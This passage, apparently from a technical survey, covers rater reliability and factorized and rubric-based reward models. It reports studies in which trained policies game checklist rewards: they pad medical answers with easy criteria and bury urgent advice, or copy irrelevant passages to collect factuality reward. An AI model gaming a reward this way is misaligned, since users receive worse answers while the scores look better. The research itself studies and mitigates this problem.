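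Nisbett and Wilson demonstrated the effect in a 1977 experiment. Students watched an interview with a lecturer who acted warmly in one recording and coldly in another, then rated his looks, mannerisms and accent. Students who saw the warm version liked these more, although he was the same man with the same accent in both. Most of them didn't realize his manner had influenced their ratings.

In the same way, a rater who likes A's fast code may find A's explanation clearer than it is. Telling the rater to ignore the code may not prevent this. Showing two versions of A with the same code but different explanations is safer, because the code then affects both impressions equally.

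Crowd workers who rate summaries seem to show a strong halo effect. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) treats two attributes in the *SummEval* data as if they were two raters and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the crowd workers, every pair of attributes has an alpha between 0.36 and 0.57. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.48 to 0.51 between different crowd workers rating the same attribute. The crowd's fluency scores therefore match its relevance scores about as well as one worker's fluency scores match another's. For all four attributes, the workers may mostly have rated their general impression of the summary.

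The same pattern would also appear if good summaries were good in all four respects, but experts who rated the same summaries separated the attributes much more. The alpha between their scores was 0.52 for coherence and relevance, 0.43 for consistency and fluency, and slightly below zero for the other four pairs. Alpha also falls when raters use different parts of the scale for two attributes, so these figures may exaggerate how sharply the experts distinguished them.

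Even experts seem to have trouble judging coherence and relevance separately. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) found that a single expert's scores for the two attributes sometimes correlated at 0.65 to 0.71. Different experts' scores for the same attribute correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, only a little higher. A reward model trained to predict the two attributes separately might therefore learn much the same thing for both.

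### Asking an AI judge one question at a time

Many developers now get their per-aspect labels from language models, which can also show a halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared models with people by having 11 models score essays that two trained people had already marked on the same traits. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's overall quality and each rater's overall strictness, then counted any remaining correlation between a rater's trait scores as halo.

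On one set of essays, the models had a median halo of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. On the other set, the median was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No model had more halo than the more affected person. These values are hard to interpret on their own, because the same people's halo fell to between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed the human marks without the models. An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for the people and the models, found more halo in the models. Sunkavalli regards the question of which has more halo as open.

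When six cheaper AI judges scored each trait in a separate request, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Separating the scores is harder for people, because a rater who has just scored an essay's organization still remembers it when scoring the grammar. A researcher could give each trait to a different person, but each rater would still read the whole essay.

AI judges also change their answers to one question when they have to answer others at the same time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared models' verdicts on checklist items judged singly with their verdicts when judging up to ten items at once. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of items. Only 36% of conversations had no changed verdicts, about what one would expect if the changes were scattered at random among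 the items. The models agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when given an identical request again, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the changes.

Training a model to match its own one-item verdicts helped in most cases. On a set of research questions, the share of answers with no changed verdicts rose from 22% to 59% for a smaller Qwen model. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, the share stayed at 36%. This training assumes that the one-item verdict is the right target, but a stable verdict can still be wrong.

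Developers can also tell the judge to keep the questions separate. When *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judges that assess images and text, asked for all the judgements in one pass, it told the judges not to let their judgement on one criterion influence another. Judging everything together still affected the models unevenly.

Asking about criteria separately rather than together may affect halo more than accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*) ran AI judges on nine sets of human-labelled texts, once with one criterion at a time and once with all criteria together. The numbers changed, but the main conclusions about the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes were the same.

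### Agreement, consistency and validity

People often call a label reliable when different raters agree on it. Labels can also be consistent over time, meaning that a rater gives the same label when asked again. Neither agreement nor consistency guarantees that a label is valid, meaning that it measures what the researcher intended. If every rater confuses the clarity of an explanation with the speed of the code, their clarity labels can agree and stay the same over time but still be invalid.

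Sunkavalli also had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent enough that a single scoring met the study's standard, but its marks averaged 189 points below the human scores. Llama 3.3 was just as consistent, and its marks averaged 30 points above them. Averaging more scores from either model would reduce random variation but would not correct these differences from the human scores.

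A constant difference in strictness would cancel if the same judge scored both outputs, since only the gap between the scores matters. Halo doesn't cancel, because it depends on what else is in each output. Mistakes that several judges share don't cancel either. On ratings of assistant replies from the dataset HelpSteer2, Rao and Callison-Burch found an average weighted kappa of 0.66 between AI judges, but only 0.31 between the judges and the human labels. Giving the same answer for every reply matched the human label 60% of the time, more often than any of the four judges did. The judges also agreed more with each other than with people on the other six datasets that used rating scales.

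Noise in the human labels could produce the same pattern, so these figures don't prove that the judges were wrong. On most sets the judges were also stricter than the people, who may have followed unwritten conventions. But developers can't use agreement between AI judges as evidence that the judges' labels would match people's.

Low agreement doesn't always mean poor labels, either. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of AI answers where people disagreed about which was better. Such pairs made up 39% of one dataset and 24% of another, excluding cases with only ties and slight preferences. The researchers traced more than three quarters of the disagreements to causes such as length, technical complexity or an ambiguous request. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other.

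If ten raters split evenly between a long answer and a short one, a researcher can find out why by asking the same ten again. Raters with different tastes will mostly repeat their choices, while raters who were guessing will change theirs about half the time. Collecting one label from each of ten more people can't show whether raters have different tastes or are guessing.

The form of the question also affects agreement. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five people label AI-generated videos in two ways. They agreed 77.3% of the time when they passed or failed a single video on a defined quality, such as whether its motion was physically plausible, and 54.7% of the time when they compared two videos.

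Chance agreement explains part of that gap. The kappas were 0.49 and 0.35, which implies that chance alone would produce about 55% agreement on the pass/fail labels but only 30% on the comparisons, so the comparisons must have offered more than two answers, such as a tie. The pass/fail labels were still more reliable, but they are less detailed because they don't rank two videos that both pass.

Lian and colleagues also cite two earlier video studies. One found about 89% agreement on yes/no checklists, and one trial in the other found a kappa below 0.1 for a rating scale. This is weak evidence that raters agree more on checklists than on scales, because the studies used different videos and different measures of agreement. Raters of QA-Feedback, a dataset of long answers to questions, also agreed more on defined errors than on which answer was better.

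### When a narrower question is easier

A simple model shows when a narrow question should produce more accurate labels. Suppose a rater perceives the true difference in each component plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent. To judge the whole, the rater adds up the perceived differences and picks the output that comes out ahead. If n components differ, the combined error has a standard deviation of √n. When A is truly better, the probability of choosing A is

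Φ((d₁ + … + d_n) / √n)

where d_i is A's true advantage in component i, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. This model uses normal errors because they are easy to add. A lead of 1 in a single component therefore wins 84% of the time, instead of the 73% under Bradley-Terry.

| A's advantage in four components | Total advantage | Combined error | Whole judged correctly | First component judged correctly |
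|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −0.5, −0.5, 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 54% | 84% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 98% | 84% |

In the first row, the advantages nearly cancel but the errors still add up, so the holistic label is close to a coin flip. Judging the whole as accurately as one rater judges the first component would take a majority vote of about 160 raters. In the second row, all the components favour A. The total advantage is four times that of a single component while the error only doubles, so splitting the question up makes the rater less accurate.

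More generally, the first component is easier to judge than the whole if d₁ is greater than the total divided by √n. With four components, this means d₁ must be larger than the sum of the other three advantages. Isolation therefore helps most when an output has one clear strength and several weaknesses, and least when one output is better in every way, in which case the researcher probably doesn't need it.

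The percentages in the last two columns refer to different questions. If the last advantage in the first row were −0.2 instead of 0.2, B would be slightly better overall, but 84% of raters would still prefer A's first component. A developer who used a label for the first component to choose between the whole outputs would usually choose the worse one.

The calculation also assumes that the rater can ignore the other components. With a halo effect, the rater's impression of those components influences the judgement of the first. Suppose the rater adds half of the perceived advantage in the other three components to the perceived advantage in the first. In the first row, the average perceived advantage then falls from 1 to 0.6, the error grows to about 1.32, and accuracy drops from 84% to 67%.

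If A's first component were better by only 0.3, the same halo would reduce its average perceived advantage to −0.1, and each rater would be right 47% of the time. Adding raters would make the majority less accurate, and a majority of 1,000 raters would be wrong about 97% of the time. In a one-component comparison, the other components are identical and add nothing to the difference, so this problem disappears.

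Raters also make errors unrelated to the number of components, for instance because they are tired or click the wrong button. We can represent these by adding another error with a standard deviation of 1 to every judgement. In the second row, accuracy on the whole output falls only from 98% to 96%, while accuracy on the first component falls from 84% to 76%.

This fixed error limits how finely a researcher can divide an output. Suppose an explanation with an advantage of 1 consists of four equally good pieces, each with an advantage of 0.25 and a quarter of the original error variance. A fully attentive rater would judge a single piece correctly 69% of the time, but a rater with the fixed error would do so only 59% of the time. Dividing the explanation into 16 pieces would reduce the second figure to 52%, so the labels would be mostly noise.

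### How often people repeat a choice

The most direct way to measure a rater's errors is to ask the same question twice. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues did this in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2026), when they repeated eight published conjoint studies with new participants. Each person chose between two profiles five times, then saw the first pair again with the left and right sides swapped. Depending on the study, people chose the same profile 73.0% to 80.7% of the time. None of the 9,472 people across all the surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

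Two answers to the same question match when both are right or both are slips, so if each answer has a probability τ of being a slip, the repeat rate is 1 − 2τ(1 − τ). A repeat rate of 75% means that about 15% of the choices are slips. A reward model that predicted everyone's true preferences perfectly would match only about 85% of such labels.

Slips also make effects look smaller. If they are unrelated to people's preferences, they multiply every average marginal component effect by 1 − 2τ, where τ is the slip rate. With 15% slips, a component that really changes support by 10 percentage points appears to change it by 7. Clayton and colleagues recommend estimating τ from a repeated question and dividing the measured effects by 1 − 2τ. Comparisons between groups of raters need particular care, because a group that makes more slips will seem to care less about every component.

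Questions about a single issue produced more consistent answers. In a separate survey, people chose between political candidates and also answered ordinary questions about the same attributes, such as the proper size of government. About a week later, they repeated 79.5% of their choices and 86.7% to 97.4% of their answers to the single questions. This supports asking about one aspect at a time, although people may know their party and their views on government better than they know which of two unfamiliar explanations is clearer. Clayton and colleagues also expect the single questions to be less valid, because they leave out the trade-offs in real choices.

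The inconsistency seems hard to remove by writing better questions. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, found that across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer when a question was repeated. In four experiments with improved wording, the rate rose slightly in two and fell slightly in two, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Jenke and King attribute much of the inconsistency to randomness in how people make decisions. The estimated rate of inconsistency from a 1948 panel survey, in which people reported their vote choice twice, has a midpoint of 22%.

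People answer less consistently when they are rushed or distracted. According to the trade publication PPC Land, participants in one of Jenke and King's experiments changed their answers nearly 50% of the time when they had two seconds to respond, which is no better than guessing. With six seconds, the rate was 26%. People who said they were very preoccupied with other matters were 13 percentage points more likely to be inconsistent than people who weren't. Long AI answers take much longer than six seconds to read, so a rater who rushes through them may produce labels that are close to random.

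Clayton and colleagues found no systematic relationship between how often people repeated a choice and the complexity of the profiles, their internal consistency or the size of the differences between them. This conflicts with the simple model above, which predicts that people will repeat a choice more often when the options differ more overall, and less often when conflicting components nearly cancel. The researchers could change the repeat rate only with highly artificial profiles, and not by much.

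The size of a difference between profiles may be a poor guide to its importance for a particular person. Two candidates can have very different profiles and be equally attractive to someone who likes different things about each. Still, the assumption that every extra component adds its own error may be wrong for these surveys, so the model's percentages shouldn't be used to predict the accuracy of real labels.

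The best direct evidence on AI answers comes from a much smaller study. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to one of their own past requests, where one answer used remembered details about them. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

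This fits the idea that small differences are harder to judge, but the evidence is weak. The two rates come from 46 and 29 comparisons, and the 15-point gap between them has a standard error of about 11 points, before accounting for each person having made several comparisons. Raters could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as inconsistent, so the 58.6% rate isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected from a coin flip. The researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model. This makes the labels less noisy but removes the close cases, where a single component is most likely to change the outcome.

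### Agreeing on the aspects but not on the choice

Two raters can agree on how two answers differ and still disagree about which is better. To study this, *JudgeProfile* asked 21 AI judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes, with a separate request for each attribute. It excluded two judges from the main analysis because their attribute judgements depended heavily on which answer came first. When two of the remaining judges chose different overall winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons in which both gave a definite judgement.

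One pair consisted of two replies, A and B, to a request for a home workout. Eight of the 19 judges preferred one reply overall and 11 preferred the other. All 19 agreed that B was more specific. Eighteen gave consistent answers about which was more insightful, and all 18 chose A. The judges apparently disagreed about whether specificity or insight mattered more.

Human raters showed a similar pattern in a small study. Seven people judged 21 pairs on which the AI judges had disagreed. On average, two raters agreed on the better answer 57.6% of the time and on individual attributes 92.8% of the time. The choice of difficult pairs partly explains the low agreement on the better answer, but not the high agreement on attributes.

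Agreement may depend partly on the question. It is often obvious which of two answers is more specific, but much less obvious which is right. When AI judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness in 91.5% of comparisons, but on whether the final answer was correct in only 66.0% and on factual accuracy in only 64.2%. Asking about one attribute therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, and agreement was lowest on qualities that developers care about most.

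Even perfectly reliable labels on a long list of attributes may not show which answer a judge prefers. In *JudgeProfile*, when two judges agreed on every attribute they had both clearly judged, and there were at least 20 such attributes, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

Raters can say how much each attribute matters to them, but their answers may poorly predict their choices, as they did for the teachers who ranked essays in Mendelsohn and Cumming's experiment. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this with PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people first rated the importance of several attributes and later scored answers from 21 models. Chen and colleagues measured seven attributes with simple features of the text, such as the number of phrases that introduce another viewpoint, and checked whether people who valued an attribute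 gave more credit for the matching feature.

On average, ranking an attribute one standard deviation higher changed the credit for its feature by only 0.09 points on the 100-point scale, with a standard error of 0.08. Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, was much more strongly associated with the scores. Among answers to the same request, and with other measured features held constant, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher.

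The text features may have been the problem, because most of them matched people's perceptions poorly. The number of caution phrases in an answer, for example, had almost no relation to whether people found it safe. When Chen and colleagues instead measured how other participants perceived each model, the stated priorities did predict the scores. People who valued an attribute more gave higher scores to models that others considered strong in it. The stated priorities seem to describe fairly well which perceived qualities people value, but not which features of the text lead people to perceive those qualities.

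People rated longer answers as more "factual and informative". This could be a halo effect, or they could be right, since longer answers often contain more information. Either way, a per-aspect label for this attribute would give some of the credit to length. Measuring how much would require comparing answers that differ in length but contain the same information.

People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones, and people who had asked for longer answers gave more. The general importance they assigned to the surveyed attributes didn't predict this. A developer who wants to know how someone feels about length would therefore do better to ask about it directly or look at that person's past requests.

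Per-aspect labels are also most useful when a developer collects some holistic labels too, to learn how much each aspect counts. *JudgeProfile* kept each AI judge's attribute judgements fixed and fitted the weights on them to reference labels for the overall winner. This raised the judges' average agreement with new reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. In tests on three datasets, most of the improvement came from the first 128 to 256 labels.

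Those weights may not apply to other data. Wordier answers tended to win in one of the datasets and lose in another, so a developer who applied the first dataset's weights to the second would be rewarding wordiness where it tended to lose.

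## Reward models that score parts and aspects separately

A developer who has labels for separate aspects or spans can train a reward model on each kind of label and combine the scores into a factorized reward. The combined reward is still a single number for training, but the developer can trace a low reward to a false sentence or a missing warning.

The scores can differ by aspect, such as accuracy or completeness, and by position in the output, such as from one sentence to the next. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum over both:

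R(x, y) = Σ_k w_k Σ_j r_k(x, y, j)

Here r_k(x, y, j) is the score for aspect k in segment j of answer y to request x, and w_k is the weight of that aspect. Each aspect can have its own segments. A model can score accuracy sentence by sentence, because each sentence makes its own claims, but it has to score completeness on the whole answer. An ordinary reward model is the special case with one aspect and one segment.

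Suppose answer A's explanation has two relevant sentences, a true one about how the code uses a set and the false one, "This works for any list". The accuracy and relevance models each score every sentence +1 or −1, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The completeness model scores the whole answer −0.4, with a weight of 0.3. The true sentence then earns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, the false one earns −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, and completeness contributes −0.12, for a total of 0.48. In reinforcement learning, each amount goes to the last token of its segment, so the policy receives the −0.2 at the end of the false sentence.

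The sum assumes that each score is worth the same regardless of the others, which is false when components interact. It also lets good scores offset bad ones at a fixed rate, so in the example one more true and relevant sentence would cancel four false ones. A longer answer can also get more reward than a shorter one of the same quality. Dividing by the number of segments would remove this incentive for length, but then a useful sentence would lower the reward whenever it scored below the answer's average. If the labels have a halo effect, two aspects may partly measure the same impression, which the sum counts twice.

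### Fine-Grained RLHF

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of this approach for language models. Its models are tiny by current standards, but it remains one of the few studies that collected human labels for separate error types and used them to train a policy.

One experiment varied only the position of the reward. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, scored the results from 0 to 1. The holistic reward was 1 minus the score of the complete text. The sentence-level reward was the change that each sentence caused:

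Perspective(text before the sentence) − Perspective(text including the sentence)

These changes sum to a constant minus the score of the complete text, because the intermediate scores cancel. The two rewards therefore rank complete texts identically, but only the sentence-level reward shows where the toxicity arose. The most toxic of four outputs per prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 after training with the holistic reward and 0.081 after training with the sentence-level reward, which also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps. This is good evidence that locating a reward can help a policy learn, but it doesn't show what raters value, because Perspective supplied both the rewards and the final scores.

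For the other experiment, Wu and colleagues built QA-Feedback, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. The language model T5-large, fine-tuned on 1,000 human-written answers, wrote the outputs. Fifteen crowd workers, chosen from about 70 who took a qualification test, marked three types of error in them. Two workers labelled each of 300 examples, which gave the agreement figures below.

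| Error type | Unit the reward model scores | Agreement between workers | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence | 83% | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable claims | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% (on pairs) |

The workers rarely marked exactly the same span, so the researchers chose units large enough for the labels to agree. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Workers called 75% of the answers incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time, and the workers' 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Roughly half of the sub-sentences in the training data contained a relevance error, so 83% agreement on these errors corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66.

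Workers checked facts only in text they hadn't already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. A claim that was both false and irrelevant therefore counted only as irrelevant, and the factuality model's training skipped sentences whose only error was irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. Workers also corrected each answer, and the whole task took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing every pair among four answers.

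The relevance and factuality models read the whole answer with a marker before each segment, and predict at each marker whether the segment that follows contains an error. A segment scores +1 if the model predicts no error and −1 otherwise. Wu and colleagues examined 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all of them involved background information, which can be helpful or off-topic depending on the reader. The factuality model often made mistakes when a sentence rephrased a passage instead of copying it.

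A program built the training pairs for the completeness model. For each question, it matched every piece of the worker's corrected answer to the closest sentence in the passages, which gave a list of sentences that a complete answer should draw on. It did the same for four newly sampled answers and ranked them by their overlap with the list. This produced 6,821 pairs without further human judgement.

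The resulting model picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time. A holistic reward model, trained on 14,981 human preferences, picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their view that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous than looking for one kind of error.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the models predicted different things. A fixed rule always gives the same pair the same completeness label, but people produced the preference labels, and even a perfect model can't predict their mistakes or differences in taste. The gap shows that overlap with a list of passage sentences is easier to predict than human preference, even with less than half as many training pairs. Finding out whether separate scores predict human preferences better would require testing both reward models on the same human choices.

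### What the policy learned

Wu and colleagues trained T5-large on the weighted sum, using weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, and compared it with a policy trained on the holistic reward. Workers judged 200 answers from each. The policy trained on the weighted sum made fewer errors of every type. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. The holistic policy made fewer factual errors than the model it started from but wrote more irrelevant or repetitive text.

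Workers preferred the factorized policy on overall quality in 30.5% of cases (61) and the holistic policy in 24.5% (49), and called the other 45% ties. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The factorized policy's advantage in completeness is much less likely to be due to chance. The fairest reading is that the factorized reward clearly reduced the errors it targeted and did not harm overall quality. This is notable because the holistic policy was trained on overall preference.

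Removing one reward at a time shows how much each one limits the others. The reward models predicted the error rates in this table, and the lengths are relative to those from training with all three rewards.

| Rewards used | Sub-sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 100% |
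| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 176% |
| No factuality reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 77% |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 92% |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, because a true sentence then earned 0.5 for factuality even if it was irrelevant. With the relevance reward, a true but irrelevant sentence also loses 0.3 for each of its sub-sentences, so it gains 0.2 overall if it has no comma and loses 0.1 if it has one. Removing the relevance reward lowered the share of accurate sentences, but it added so many sentences that the total factuality reward rose by nearly half, assuming their typical length stayed the same.

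Without the factuality reward, the policy's answers were short and direct, but they didn't draw on the passages and contained made-up facts. The three rewards also conflicted when used together. The relevance score rose for about 250 training steps and then fell, while the completeness score fell and then rose.

A developer can use this competition to adjust a policy. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, the answers became about a third shorter and the share of relevant sub-sentences rose from 42.5% to 63.7%, but the share of accurate sentences fell from 86.0% to 76.0%. The error labels don't show which of these policies users would prefer, so the developer has to choose the weights on some other basis, such as holistic labels or their own judgement.

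### Checklists as rewards

More recent work replaces the trained error detectors with a language model that judges each answer against a checklist, or rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a strong model reads a reference answer and writes a separate checklist for each question. For a question about treating a patient with severe acidosis, the checklist includes using the right formula, recommending about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, and explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first.

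The simplest reward adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets and divides by the total weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. *RAR^2* (2026) describes another convention, which gives mistakes a negative weight and leaves them out of the total. In what Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the judge instead reads the whole checklist and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

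They trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and tested it on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations:

| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A checklist written by people | 34.8% |

Using a checklist scores 12 points higher than using the simplest single score. Giving the judge only a reference answer adds almost 8 points, so much of the benefit comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains. Turning the reference into a checklist adds the other 4.

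The checklist rows all use implicit aggregation, which also did better overall than the weighted sum in the main experiments. A checklist can therefore improve a reward even when its items aren't scored separately. The weights also mattered little. In a related test, a policy trained without importance labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full checklist. Keeping only the essential criteria reduced the score to 34.9%.

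### When easy points replace the important one

HealthBench scores answers with the same kind of criteria that these policies train on, so a higher score can hide a decline in other qualities. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical checklists and used an AI judge to score its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

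Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In two other comparisons, AI judges saw only the answers, without the criteria, and preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of medical cases.

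This happens because easy criteria earn reward at the same rate as hard ones. A small model often gets wrong the medical reasoning needed to judge urgency, but it can easily add a reminder to drink water. Edits to the untrained model's answers already showed this incentive. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

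The researchers then kept the criteria and changed how they combined them:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
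| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric, the study's own method, rewrites each checklist as two to five groups of criteria and gives a group its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose three criteria have equal weight w, and the policy independently meets two easy ones 90% of the time each and a hard one 20% of the time. If the reward is the weighted sum, making any criterion 10 percentage points more likely to be met raises the expected reward by 0.1w. If the three are instead grouped, with a reward of 3w only when all are met, the same improvement adds 0.1 × 3w × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.054w for an easy criterion and 0.1 × 3w × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243w for the hard one, which is 4.5 times as much.

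Grouping recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, and no reinforcement learning method in the table reached the untrained model's level. The group scores are still added together, so extra material in one group can make up for failure in another, and ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. The weighted sum's effect on appropriateness also varied by task, with drops of 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but a gain of 16.0 in writing.

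In medicine, the single score for the whole checklist did as well as ProRubric, which supports the argument for judging answers as a whole. A judge that reads all the criteria together can notice that an answer names ten possible causes but never says to call an ambulance. But in science, the single score recovered little, and ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered more than twice as much.

### Minimums, gates and changing weights

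Requiring an answer to meet every criterion in a group is the same as taking the minimum of its yes/no scores. If the scores are graded instead, an answer that gets 0.9 for tone and 0.2 for accuracy receives the minimum, 0.2, and improving its tone doesn't raise its reward. The drawback is that the lowest score may be one the judge got wrong, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of criteria.

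A gate is less strict. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) computes a weighted sum, but sets the reward to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. It also sets the reward to zero for repetition loops and mixed languages. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives a penalty score only to the dimension in which a strict criterion is violated, and still counts the other dimensions.

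Hard rules can leave a policy with nothing to learn from. GRPO compares several answers to the same request, so if they all fail the gate, they all get zero reward and zero advantage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar problem when all the criteria were merged into one group. In about two thirds of the sets of answers, every answer received the same reward, and coverage was lower than with several groups.

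Some criteria make sense only if others hold. For example, credit for explaining why a set makes the function fast should depend on the code using a set. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents such dependencies as a graph for each request and computes the reward from the probabilities the graph implies. This handles interactions between criteria directly, provided that the graph captures the right dependencies.

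The weights can also vary with the request or the state of training. *Focal Reward* (2026) describes methods that do this and notes that most adjust the weights of broad objectives, such as helpfulness, rather than those of individual criteria. Variable weights are useful when an aspect matters for some requests but not others. Conciseness, for example, might matter for a quick question but not for a tutorial.

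*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on one group of criteria at a time instead of summing all the scores. It argues that summing shrinks the differences between answers' scores. If M group scores have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M. With four groups and ρ = 0.3, that is less than half of σ². The shrinkage alone shouldn't matter in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. It matters only if the differences shrink faster than the judge's random errors, which averaging also reduces.

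### Equal weights and unequal influence

Giving all criteria equal weights may not make them count equally. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that score each criterion by the log-probability of answering "yes" minus that of answering "no". They define a criterion's gain as its average score for responses that meet it minus its average score for responses that don't.

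Suppose a judge typically gives +12 or −12 for whether the code keeps the items in order, which is easy to check, and +2 or −2 each for whether the explanation is clear and whether the example is helpful. An answer that only keeps the order scores 12 − 2 − 2 = 8, while one that meets only the other two criteria scores −12 + 2 + 2 = −8. The answer that meets fewer criteria scores 16 points higher, even though the judge is right about every criterion.

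Fan and colleagues divide the gap between two answers' average scores into three terms: the gap if all gains were equal, the effect of unequal gains, and the judge's remaining errors. In this example, the answer that meets two criteria trails by 5.3, because its first term is +3.6 and its second is −8.9. In their data, the judge Mistral-7B had an average gain of 22, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. It ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favoured the better answer and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one.

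Rescaling the scores to equalize the gains reduced the share of sets that the judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the researchers used the true labels to find the right scale. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the errors in that criterion's score, and the criteria with small gains are often the ones where the judge's scores are most uncertain. Fan and colleagues instead keep each score between typical low and high values for the current set of answers, which ranked answers best among the methods they compared.

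They define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria. If users care more about some criteria than others, a ranking that fits this definition perfectly could still put the worse answer first.

### Scores for parts without labels for parts

All of these rewards need someone to name the aspects in advance. Other methods try to derive a score for each part from preferences between whole outputs.

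The simplest method reads the reward model's score after every token and gives each token the change it causes, as the toxicity experiment did for sentences. The changes add up to the final score minus the score for the request alone, so the policy's overall goal stays the same. *R3HF* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2024) trained LLaMA-7B this way to answer questions. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers in 59.5% of cases and the starting model's in 20.5%. With one reward at the end, the figures were 37.5% and 38.0%, so the baseline was weak, no better than the model without reinforcement learning.

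Ordinary reward models learn only from scores at the end of an answer. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested seven of these models by having them score pairs of answers at their halfway points. The models picked the eventual winner 48% to 60% of the time, little better than guessing.

Nikulkov's remedy, temporally coherent reward modeling, adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. One is the squared gap between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other is the squared gap between neighbouring scores. Training holds the later score in each gap fixed, so that the intermediate scores adjust to the final one. Since the mean minimizes the expected squared error, each score should approach

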